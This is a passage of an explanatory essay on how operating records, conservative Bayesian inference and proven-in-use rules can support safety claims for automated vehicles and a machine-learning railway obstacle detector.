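The precision of a crash rate depends on the number of crashes, and only indirectly on the number of miles. For k crashes, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96/√k of the estimate in each direction. With 183 injury crashes, that is about 14%. With three serious crashes, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact interval runs from about a fifth of the observed rate to nearly three times that rate. Estimating a fatal-crash rate to within 20% would take 96 fatal crashes, which is the basis for Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles.

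Deaths in driverless car crashes can't be reliably estimated from injury crashes using the human ratio between the two, because that ratio may not hold for driverless cars. Waymo's figures are too few to test this for deaths alone, but they do allow a test for serious and fatal crashes together. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious or fatal. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes should have included about 10 serious or fatal ones. There were about three, and the chance of so few would be less than 1% if the human ratio applied.

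The stand-in was too pessimistic here, which is the safer error, but it could be too optimistic in other cases. The human ratio depends on how human drivers cause deaths. Road departures, rollovers and collisions with fixed objects account for 27% of US road deaths, and people often die in them because a driver was speeding, drunk or asleep. A network has other weaknesses. It might always stop behind queued cars but fail to recognise someone lying in the road at night. A fleet using that network would have very few minor crashes but an unacceptable number of deaths.

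Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and Jang's results suggest that in most of them another vehicle hit the Waymo. These collisions provide little evidence about whether the network recognises people. Pedestrian injuries are a better guide to pedestrian deaths, since both usually begin with the same kind of mistake. Seven such crashes instead of 93 is encouraging, but the estimate is less precise because it uses far fewer crashes.

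Developers have also counted disengagements, when a supervising driver takes control from the system. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* explains that this measure is appealing because "almost an accident" happens far more often than an accident. Zhao and colleagues consider it dangerous to read a falling rate of disengagements as rising safety. As a system improves, its drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to take over when they should. A company can also reduce disengagements to improve its figures without making the car safer.

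### Safer than a person, or safe enough

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still have a failure rate that an industrial assessor would reject. People who favour the human benchmark point out that the alternative to a driverless taxi is usually a human-driven car, so delaying a taxi that injures fewer people would lead to more deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that cars released while they are still worse than the average driver might improve sooner and save more lives overall, although a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. On this view, Waymo's results on injuries are already strong evidence, and the missing result on deaths will come with time.

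However, the average driver is an odd standard because the average includes people who should not be driving. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Without those crashes, the death rate would be roughly 0.8 per 100 million miles, and showing that automated vehicles match it would take about 380 million miles without a death instead of 224 million. Waymo says it cannot compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles such drivers travel.

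Others want an absolute target. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that a car only as good as a human driver would not deliver what automation promises. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites proposals for cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than people. The stricter proposal comes close to aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours. At 25 miles an hour, supporting that rate would take 75 billion miles without a failure, or about 375 years of driving at Waymo's pace in early 2026. Americans together drive that far in nine days, so a very large fleet could cover the distance, but its cars would already be in wide use before the evidence existed.

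IEC 61508 follows the absolute approach, in which analysts derive a SIL from the tolerable risk rather than from the performance of whoever did the job before. Even if the supplier of the train's detector showed that it misses fewer obstacles than train drivers do, the detector could still fall short of the required SIL. Waymo does not treat its crash record as proof of adequate safety either. It presents the figures as a retrospective check, and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new software version is safe enough to release.

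## Whether past operation represents future operation

Waymo's miles are evidence about its cars on the streets where they drove, with the software they had at the time. Every operating history is limited in this way. Under the zero-failure formula, 300,000 failure-free hours support a claim about later hours only if the later hours are like the earlier ones. A supplier who moves the train's obstacle detector to another line, or retrains it, has to show that the earlier hours are still relevant.

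### The conditions for using a record

Ladkin and Littlewood list what must be true before anyone applies the formula:

- The runs are independent, so one result has no effect on the next, and the chance of failure stays constant.
- The log contains every failure, including any that another fault hid.
- The system stays the same and starts each run in the same defined state.
- Inputs in the new use follow the same distribution as those in the record.

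They also want very high assurance that no unnoticed feature of the surroundings influenced the results.

In one of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a client wants to use an existing operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, three times what the lenient convention requires. They reject the claim because an operating system keeps information in memory from start-up to shut-down. The whole timed sequence of inputs over that period therefore counts as a single input, and hardly any such sequence occurs twice. The Linux kernel also leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so its runs don't begin in the same state.

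A frozen network such as the train's detector does better here, because the score it gives an image depends on that image alone. The software around the network may track objects from image to image, but engineers can clear its memory after each encounter and count the encounter as one run.

Dependence on conditions nobody has noticed is harder to deal with. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Logs of ordinary operation would not have revealed the dependence, because the signal was always present. A network can acquire a similar dependence in training. If nearly everyone in the training images wore a high-visibility vest, the detector may have learned to detect vests rather than people, and its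 record would look excellent on a line where only track workers in vests cross.

Their argument for requiring an identical input distribution relies on the example of a maintenance mode. In some critical programs, a particular combination of inputs switches on a mode that lets a technician inspect internal data, and the program does not do its normal job while this mode is on. The supplier's operating history leaves the mode out because it isn't normal use. If the customer's plant occasionally produces that combination by chance, the program will fail there, even though the two sets of inputs otherwise match.

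"Identical" is still stricter than the arithmetic requires. Suppose that no group of inputs changes its share of use by more than d. The chance of failure on a demand can then rise by at most d. If a record supports a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and the input that triggers the maintenance mode makes up 1 in 1,000 of the new demands, the new limit is

0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002.

A close match is therefore good enough for a modest claim, but the supplier has to know the size of any mismatch to about the same precision as the target. For SIL 4 on demand, the supplier has to show that the mix of images on the new line differs from the mix in past operation by less than about 1 in 10,000, although nobody can list the kinds of image.

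Ladkin and Littlewood go further and say that future use would have to repeat exactly the inputs in the log. The mathematics requires only that new inputs come from the same source in the same proportions, just as an opinion poll can predict the votes of people it didn't question. Ladkin and Littlewood call it a "mystery" how anyone could demonstrate even this weaker condition for a practical system.

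### Jones's objection and Ladkin's answer

Derek Jones, a software analyst, replied to Ladkin and Littlewood on a system safety mailing list in March 2015 that he could not see how their model was useful. They had chosen one kind of random process and added that the model works only if the data have the right properties. He argued that he could have chosen any other distribution, added the same warning and been just as correct. He thought engineers should find out which distribution their data follow and use the analysis that suits it.

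Ladkin answered that he was offering a description, not a model. A model only resembles the world, so its conclusions may be wrong. A description is either true of a given program or not, and when it is true, so are its conclusions, just as arithmetic gives the right answer when five children share apples. The traditional example is drawing black and white balls from an urn and putting each one back. If a program's successes and failures meet the same conditions as the draws, the same mathematics applies to them. Jones asked for empirical data. Ladkin replied that data are no use without a valid method of drawing conclusions from them, and Jones responded that theory without data is speculative at best. In 2022 other critics called the method flawed. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) answered that their examples did not meet the method's conditions.

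Ladkin is right about the logic, and Jones's alternative doesn't work for a log without failures, which contains no failure times to fit a distribution to. But Jones has a point about usefulness, since a method helps few engineers if they can rarely show that its conditions hold. Matthew Squair, another member of the list, suggested treating the conditions as design instructions, because engineers control the software and can build it to match the mathematics closely enough. The detector's supplier can partly follow this advice by freezing the weights and clearing the tracker's memory, but it can't control what appears on the track.

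### Images are not separate trials

The detector processes 36,000 images an hour, so a supplier might hope to collect 3,000 clean trials in five minutes. But successive images of one person are nearly the same. When each pair of results in a group of m has a correlation of ρ, the group is worth only

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent results. Fifty images of one person, with a correlation of 0.9, are worth

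50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1.

Three thousand images without a miss would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the miss rate, which is within SIL 3 on demand, if the images were independent. If they show 60 people in 50 images each, they support a limit of only about 1 in 20. Even the 60 encounters may not be independent, for example if they all happened at one station on one sunny afternoon.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) work out what an assessor may conclude when it is doubtful that a program's runs are independent. They describe the program by two probabilities, that any run fails and that a run fails straight after a failure. The runs are independent if the two are equal, but if the second is higher, both failures and successes come in clusters.

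Their most surprising result is that a long record without failures can reduce confidence in a program. As a simplified example, suppose an assessor considers three possibilities. The assessor gives a 75% probability that each run independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing, which is good enough, and a 24% probability that this chance is 1 in 10,000. The remaining 1% is the probability that the first run has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing and every later run repeats its result. The table shows the assessor's confidence that the program is good enough, with and without the third possibility.

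| Clean runs | Independence certain | 1% doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

A good program that fails independently has only a 0.005% chance of completing a million runs without failure, while a program that always repeats its first result has a 99.99% chance. A failure-free record is therefore much stronger evidence for the second program. In practice, a program could appear to repeat its first result because all the tests were easy, or because whoever judged the results never noticed a failure.

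Salako and Zhao prove that any such doubt, however small, eventually has this effect unless the program may be free of faults. They accept that possibility for simple nuclear protection software but not for automated vehicles, which rely on imperfect machine learning. In one of their examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a limit of about 5 failures in 100,000 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. An assessor who starts by giving a 0.35% probability that results cluster can support a limit of only 1 in 10, about 2,000 times worse. An assessor can even be more confident after a few failures than after none, because a failure among successes rules out the possibility that every run repeats the first run's result.

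These are worst cases because Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference, which derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with a few stated beliefs and the data. An assessor who has evidence against the pessimistic explanations can dismiss them. For the detector, that evidence might be that the record includes fog, darkness and people lying down, and that reviewers spotted errors deliberately inserted into the log.

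### Failures that never reach the log

When the detector wrongly reports a clear track, its output looks the same as when the track is clear. If the supplier compiles the list of obstacles from the detector's alarms, the list will omit any obstacle the detector missed.

Undercounting weakens a clean record in proportion. If reviewers notice a share q of all failures, T hours without a recorded failure support a limit of only

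3 ÷ (q × T)

per hour at 95% confidence. If they notice one failure in ten, SIL 1 takes 3 million hours instead of 300,000. The supplier can estimate q by planting known misses in the video and counting how many the reviewers find. That estimate may be too high, since a figure dark enough for the network to miss is also easy for a person to miss.

Operating records can also depend on simulation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in an automated car that repeatedly either allows the planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by allowing a dangerous movement or by intervening needlessly. Later events usually show whether it was right to allow a movement. If it brakes and the outcome is safe, however, the braking may still have been unnecessary, so engineers have to simulate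 what would have happened without it, and those log entries are only as reliable as the simulation.

Salako and Muhammad ask what an assessor loses if the log counts failures without recording their type. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. In their example, the assessor is at first 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about one decision in 10 billion. The monitor fails once after some 900 billion decisions without a failure, or 25 million hours at ten decisions a second. The table shows how much more failure-free operation the assessor needs to regain 95% confidence in the limit that the record supported before the failure.

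| What the assessor knows | Further clean decisions | Hours at ten a second |
|---|---|---|
| One failure, type unknown | about 10 billion | about 280,000 |
| One failure, type known | about 10,000 billion | about 280 million |
| Type known, and a good monitor might never fail in that way | no number is enough | – |

A log that omits the type of failure gives a more optimistic answer than one that records it. If a good monitor would almost never allow a dangerous movement, a monitor that has just allowed one is probably not good. An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred cannot draw that conclusion and regains confidence too soon. The remedy is to repeat the calculation for each type of failure that could have occurred and accept the worst result.

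The targets in Salako and Muhammad's example are illustrative and are not derived from the requirements for a real car. The calculation also assumes that every log entry is correct and that neither the software nor its surroundings change.

### When a rare condition becomes common

Suppose the detector has served a mild coastal line, where heavy snow falls in 1 hour out of 10,000. It fails once in 1,000 hours of snow and never in other weather. Its overall rate is

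1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour,

the upper limit of SIL 3. The operator then moves it to a mountain line, where snow falls in 1 hour out of 100. The rate becomes

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000 per hour,

the upper limit of SIL 1. The detector hasn't changed, but it is now a hundred times as dangerous.

The old log may not reveal the problem. Three million hours on the coast include about 300 hours of snow, and the detector has a 74% chance of not failing during those hours. The zero-failure formula would then support an upper limit of one failure per million hours, which is a tenth of the true rate in the mountains.

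A careful supplier would analyze snow separately. Three hundred failure-free hours in snow support an upper limit of only 1 failure per 100 hours of snow. On the mountain line, that allows one failure in 10,000 hours overall, which is too many even for SIL 1. This method works only if the relevant condition was recorded. Weather is easy to log, but the detector might have trouble with a pale coat against low sun on wet rails, and no operator records that.

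Software that had worked on Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5 because its inputs changed. The inquiry board reported in July 1996 that the new rocket built up horizontal speed five times as fast as the old one. Engineers had identified seven number conversions that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they believed that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The calculation that used the failed conversion served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5, but it continued for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement. Nobody had tested the software with the new rocket's expected trajectory.

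Engineers could have avoided that mistake by comparing one speed on the two rockets on paper. There is no similarly short list of quantities for comparing images from two railway lines.

Inputs within the specification can also cause failures. Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, describes a hypothetical temperature sensor with half a million failure-free hours, more than enough for SIL 1 by the lenient convention. It normally works at about 100°C. On rare occasions the air reaches 500°C, after which the operators shut down the plant and the software restarts. A new customer's plant reaches 500°C for a few hours every day. The supplier has also had to fit new chips, which report more errors in harsh conditions. The error reports now arrive four at a time, overflow the memory set aside for them and stop the software about once every two weeks. SIL 1 allows one failure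 in about 11 years.

Both uses were within the sensor's specification, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 required only that they be "sufficiently similar". The part that failed also kept the log. Ladkin asks whether it would have recorded its own failure, which is a reason to doubt the earlier hours logged without a failure too.

### How networks behave outside their training conditions

The risk of moving a network to unfamiliar conditions depends on how quickly its performance declines there. In 2020 Lohn tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. He altered each one in ten ways, including blur, random noise, darkening, brightening and covering part of the picture, at ten strengths from slight but noticeable to severe. He then ran five standard networks on the results without retraining them.

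Accuracy fell gradually in most cases, and Lohn concluded that networks are less brittle than they are reputed to be. Covering many small patches of an image, somewhat as falling snow would, reduced accuracy more than covering one large patch of the same total area. The networks also had different weaknesses. Two coped well with changes in brightness and two others with noise, but one of the two that coped well with noise did badly on brightness.

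He found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. On one set of clearly read newspaper text, it got 3% of words wrong, and people got 5% wrong on the same recordings. The error rates were 23% for the system and 22% for people with Indian accents, and 22% and 12% with real background noise.

A gradual decline in average accuracy is less reassuring than it seems. The detector may go from right to wrong quite suddenly on each photograph, and the average still falls smoothly because this happens at different strengths for different photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the test also cannot measure small changes. If snow made the detector a hundred times as dangerous by raising its miss rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, accuracy would drop by a tenth of a percentage point, about one photograph in this test.

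Newer networks cope much better. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues reported that the best ones were more accurate than people on most of their sets of distorted images. The same year, OpenAI compared its CLIP model, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both got 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, CLIP got 72% right and the other network 33%. Broad training clearly helps, but a record of results on familiar photographs could not have shown which network would cope with unfamiliar ones, because the two scored the same.

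Lohn suggests an additional kind of SIL for unfamiliar conditions. Certifiers would estimate how often the system receives inputs at various distances from its training data, perhaps in five steps from "in-distribution" to "very far", and set an acceptable failure rate for each. This extends the snow calculation to more categories. The frequencies on the new line are still hard to estimate because they can't be taken from the old log.

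### Retraining and new versions

In 2021 Yan and colleagues at Amazon replaced an ImageNet network with a more accurate one. The new network made fewer mistakes overall, but on about 4% of the test pictures it was wrong where the old one had been right. The old network's hours of failure-free operation might have depended on classifying pictures like those correctly.

Morikawa and Matsubara explain that engineers have to validate the whole system again after retraining, because they cannot trace its effects in detail the way they can trace those of a small change to ordinary code. Morikawa and Matsubara also read the proven-in-use rules as excluding operating hours from before the retraining.

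Ladkin takes an equally strict view of conventional software. After the failures in his story, the supplier repairs the sensor's program and issues version 1.5. The supplier can't claim that this version is proven in use, because version 1.4 was "disproven in use" and nobody knows what other faults remain. The supplier can still defend the product because the part that reads temperatures is separate from the faulty logging part, the repair did not change it, and the supplier has a formal argument that it works. A retrained network seldom has an unchanged part that does a separate job.

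Frequent updates therefore keep each version's record short. If the operator of 100 trains retrains the detector every three months, each version collects 125,000 hours. Without a failure, those hours support an upper limit of 2.4 failures per 100,000 hours, which is too high for SIL 1. The fleet would have 5 million hours after ten years, but no version would have more than 125,000. It seems wasteful to ignore the old hours, since the new network learned a similar task from much of the same data, and statisticians have methods for applying some of the old evidence to the new version.

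Even in conventional software, a new version can invalidate part of a long operating record, as happened with the Airbus A320, which had been in service since 1988. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, and several people went to hospital after it landed. On 28 November, Airbus stated that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify elevator and aileron computers that ran software version L104, generally by going back to the earlier L103+. The action covered about 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only the software change.

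Thirty-seven years of A320 flights were poor evidence about how L104 would handle corrupted data. As with the GPS jammer, an ordinary log of commands and sensor readings would not contain the trigger. The long record was still useful because airlines could return to an earlier version with years of service. The detector's supplier can keep the same option by storing each version's weights and keeping a separate log for each.

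## Whether other evidence can shorten the history required

If the supplier retrains the train's obstacle detector every three months, no version collects enough hours for SIL 1. But its engineers have also tested the detector and watched earlier versions run, and they may have added a monitor. The zero-failure formula leaves all of this out. An assessor can include it by using Bayes' rule and starting from a prior belief that reflects it.

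### Starting from part of a belief

A prior is a probability distribution that describes what an assessor believes about the failure rate before seeing the record. A full prior covers every possible rate, so the assessor has to say how likely the detector is to miss fewer than 1 person in 10,000, fewer than 1 in 20,000, and so on. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that software experts can do this accurately. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities well, but they find out every day whether they were right. An expert on critical software sees few products in a career and rarely learns the true failure rate of a good one.

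Assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, such as the flat prior that gave only an even chance of repeating a failure-free record. The choice hardly matters when the record contains many failures, because the data outweigh it, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the conclusion may depend mostly on the curve when there are none.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 80% sure that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000". The method applies Bayes' rule to every prior consistent with that statement and reports the least favourable result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) develops an early version for an expert who makes a single claim and admits some doubt about it.

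The doubt can matter more than the claim. Strigini gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails on one mission in ten million, but thinks it would fail on one in 100 if that is wrong. The overall chance of failure is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in 1,000. Improving the claim from one in ten million to one in ten billion would make almost no difference. A thousand missions without a failure would make a large one, because a system that fails on one mission in 100 is very unlikely to get through them.

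### The chance that there is no fault at all

Suppose the assessor is prepared to state only q, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. A system without one never fails dangerously. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the record so far. If its failure rate is constant, its chance of getting through the record and then as long again is x². Before anyone sees the record, the chance that it will be clean is therefore

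q + (1 − q)x,

and the chance that it will be clean and that an equally long period will follow without a failure is

q + (1 − q)x².

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the chance that a system with a clean record does as well again:

(q + (1 − q)x²) ÷ (q + (1 − q)x).

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method takes the lowest value of this fraction for any x from 0 to 1. If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed by now, so the clean record nearly proves that there is no fault. If x is close to 1, even a faulty system hardly ever fails. The worst case lies between these, at x = √q ÷ (1 + √q), where the fraction equals

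2√q ÷ (1 + √q).

That is 83% for q = 0.5 and 97% for q = 0.9.

This assumes that a faulty system would have one particular failure rate. Spreading the belief over many rates cannot make the result worse, because the fraction would then contain the average of x and the average of x². The average of x² is never less than the square of the average of x.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate the q needed for other periods. The table rearranges some of their results to show how long a clean record must be to give a 95% chance of getting through a future period.

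| Probability of no dangerous fault | Clean record needed, relative to the future period |
|---|---|
| Not stated (flat prior) | 19 times as long |
| 0.5 | 5 times as long |
| 0.82 | Equally long |
| 0.9 | A third as long |
| 0.92 | A fifth as long |

As the future period gets longer, the worst-case chance of surviving it falls towards q but never below it. A claim about q also holds on a different railway line that has no new kinds of obstacle, however often each kind appears there. The rest of the calculation requires the usual conditions of independent demands, an unchanged system and a log that contains every failure.

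### Where such a belief could come from

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for q. A company may have built a series of similar products that turned out to be fault-free, or its checks may be known to catch a very high share of faults. They admit that nobody can be certain the earlier products had no faults, only that the products survived close scrutiny and long use.

Neither source helps with the train's detector, which its engineers have already seen give wrong answers on test images. Those errors do not quite make q zero, because a wrong answer on one image need not mean a missed person. But the detector counts as fault-free only if it never misses anyone in any conditions it could meet, and no company has a series of detectors like that. Bishop and colleagues consider a zero failure probability generally implausible for vehicle control functions that rely on machine learning.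 A small network with a complete proof may be an exception. Its q would be the chance that the proof, the specification and the computer's arithmetic are all sound.

Engineers can more easily defend such a belief about a simple monitor next to the network. In *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, Ladkin explains why this permits a multiplication that is unsafe for two ordinary channels. Both channels can fail together only if the network fails and the monitor contains a fault. If the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the monitor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a fault, they fail together on at most

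0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of demands,

before any allowance for shared causes such as a misunderstood requirement. The calculation assumes that a faulty monitor fails every time the network does. Difficult obstacles, which make two ordinary channels fail together, therefore can't make the result any worse.

A belief of this kind can also be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems that had passed thorough and costly safety checks. The early Space Shuttle software was also expensive to develop, yet it had a 1-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

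### Beliefs about the rate, and records with failures

An assessor who cannot justify any confidence that a system is perfect may still be fairly sure that its failure probability is below some very low limit. Over a short enough period, this belief has nearly the same effect as a belief in perfection. Over a long one, the method treats the failure probability as if it were exactly at the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 demands, the method never supports a better figure, even after a billion failure-free demands. Bishop and colleagues say that such a prediction would be neither useful nor credible, and that developers would need further verification evidence to lower the limit.

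*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves a more general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into ranges and states how likely each range is. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% chance that the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000, a 40% chance that it misses between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and a 10% chance that it misses more than 1 in 100. The table shows the worst-case chance that it detects all of the next 1,000 obstacles, calculated from the paper's formulas.

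| Record | Chance of detecting the next 1,000 obstacles |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| 10,000 detected, none missed | 88% |
| 10,000 detected, one missed | less than 0.01% |

The seemingly absurd collapse after one miss happens because the range up to 1 in 10,000 includes zero, and the least favourable prior puts the whole 50% at zero. A single miss rules out a perfect detector and so removes that 50%. The worst case then puts the remaining belief at 1 in 100 or above. The assessor can avoid this by also stating, for example, that no detector is perfect or how the 50% is divided within its range. As the ranges become narrower, the result approaches that of a full prior.

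Salako and Muhammad also stress that no single prior is the worst case for every question. The prior that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands may give an optimistic estimate of the failure rate. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

### The RAND mileage with a prior

The zero-failure formula requires an automated car to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as American drivers were in 2013. Zhao and colleagues recalculate this distance for a company that set out to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor assigns a probability θ that the company has succeeded. The death rate for human drivers is H = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the company's goal is G = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

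In the worst case, a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that fails does so by being very slightly more dangerous than a human driver, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. Each death-free mile then favours the good car a little. After n miles, the odds that the car is good have risen by a factor of about exp(n(H − G)). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the distance required is

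n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (H − G).

| Belief before testing that the car meets the goal | Factor by which the record must raise the odds | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |

Zhao and colleagues give the 90% and 10% results, and the 50% row follows from the formula. Compared with RAND's figure, a 90% belief reduces the required distance by 206 million miles, and a 10% belief increases it by 201 million. With a 50% belief, the required distance is almost the same as RAND's.

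The result depends mostly on the 90% belief, which is a bold one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it might come from simple safety subsystems, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But a simple monitor won't catch every mistake in city traffic. The calculation also assumes that the car doesn't change and that each mile is an independent trial with the same risk. And however many miles the car drives, the calculation can't support a claim of lower risk than the company's goal, because the assessor stated no belief about anything lower.

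One death greatly increases the distance required. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines can fail too. By their method, an assessor who began with a 90% belief needs about 1.6 billion miles to claim human parity after one death, 23 times the distance without one. The zero-failure approach, extended to allow one death, needs 435 million. Their figure is higher because the worst-case prior puts the assessor's 90% belief at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death would be almost impossible, so one death nearly eliminates that belief. The distance depends heavily on this assumed minimum rate, which nobody can measure. If it were 10⁻¹² instead, 920 million miles would be enough.

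Waymo's 271 million driverless miles would easily pass the 69-million-mile test if they included no deaths and came from one unchanging system. If they included even one death, they would be far too few to pass.

### Letting a fleet grow as its record grows

Operators can also make a smaller claim, such as that the fleet will probably operate safely for the next few months. If it does, they can use the longer record to justify a longer period of operation or a larger fleet. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping".

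With q = 0.92, a clean record gives at least a 95% chance of operating without an accident for about five times as long. If five vehicles in a factory or mine run for two years without an accident, their 120 vehicle-months support another 600, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. But if production adds ten vehicles to the fleet every month, the fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If production adds only three a month in the first year, the period covered never falls below 15 months. The operator can therefore control the risk by adjusting the rate of production.

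When production is steady from the start, total operation grows with the square of time. If a clean record supports k times as much operation again, and the fleet has run for time t, the further time s that it covers satisfies

(t + s)² = (k + 1) × t².

For k = 5, s is about 1.45t, so one year without an accident covers nearly another year and a half.

The value of q matters even more over many steps than over one. With a flat prior, a fleet could also proceed in steps that each have a 95% chance of success, but each step would lengthen the record by only about 5%. Doubling the record would take 14 steps, and the chance of getting through all of them is about one half. If the assessor can defend a q of 0.92, the chance that the design ever causes an accident is at most 8%, however many steps there are.

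Bishop and colleagues give an example with ordinary cars, where the decision maker starts out 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres. One car runs for a month, then three cars run for a month, then nine. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without an accident, they support another 39, or about four months for the nine cars. Each step after the first has at least a 90% chance of passing without an accident. For the first car's first month, the guaranteed chance is only about 80%, and it comes entirely from the prior because there is no operating record yet.

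*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes that airliner certification already works this way implicitly. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D, and in their view meeting more objectives raises q, the confidence that the software has no dangerous fault. A thousand test flights can't support a prediction about the hundreds of millions of flights that a successful type may make, but together with a high q they can support one about the first six months of a small fleet. Those six months then help to justify the next six. In 2014 this was still a hypothesis, which Rushby and colleagues planned to test by asking certifiers what values of q they would accept and counting how many certified systems had never failed.

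Bootstrapping works only if the vehicles and their use stay the same between steps, and if early vehicles meet the same mix of conditions as the later fleet. A single test car, for example, cannot cover every region where thousands of cars will drive. In the simplest version, one accident destroys the confidence gained, because it proves that there was a fault. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend that version for simple vehicles on closed sites and for the first trials of cars on public roads. A large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident, and their method does not cover how to continue after it.

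### Taking evidence to a new version

An old version's hours are useful evidence about a new version if the new one is probably no worse. In the same analysis of automated cars, Zhao and colleagues add a belief φ that the new version's death rate is no higher than the old one's. The old version has driven the 69 million death-free miles that its own claim required. The table shows how many more death-free miles the new version needs to support the same claim of human parity at 95% confidence.

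| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80% confidence in the comparison, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it is probably safer. The old version's assessment started from a 90% belief that it met the goal. The new version's assessment benefits from that belief only through the comparison, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the supplier can defend a 90% belief for the new version directly, starting again from that belief would take fewer miles.

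A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. If that version runs for billions of miles without a death, the worst-case explanation is that it was exceptionally good and the new one is not. The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to a new place. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that moves from an area where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are, and assumes a 90% belief that it will be no less safe there. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area raise the worst-case confidence from 84% to 90%, and further old scenarios add almost nothing.

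To justify φ for the obstacle detector, the supplier could run both versions on the same recorded encounters. Like comparisons of development methods, this works at modest miss rates, but the supplier would learn little if both versions hardly ever miss.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

In simulation, engineers can test rare situations more often than they occur in real use. To correct for this, they weight each simulated encounter by its frequency in real use divided by its frequency in the test. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

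Suppose one obstacle in 10,000 is a person lying on the track, and the detector misses one in 100 of these people and nothing else. It therefore misses one obstacle in a million. The engineers set up a simulation in which half of all encounters involve a person lying down. Each of these encounters has a weight of

0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

| | Real proportions | Half with a person lying down |
|---|---|---|
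| Simulated encounters | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Encounters with a person lying down | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected misses | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each miss | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated miss rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Both tests estimate the rate equally well, but the weighted one needs 5,000 times fewer encounters.

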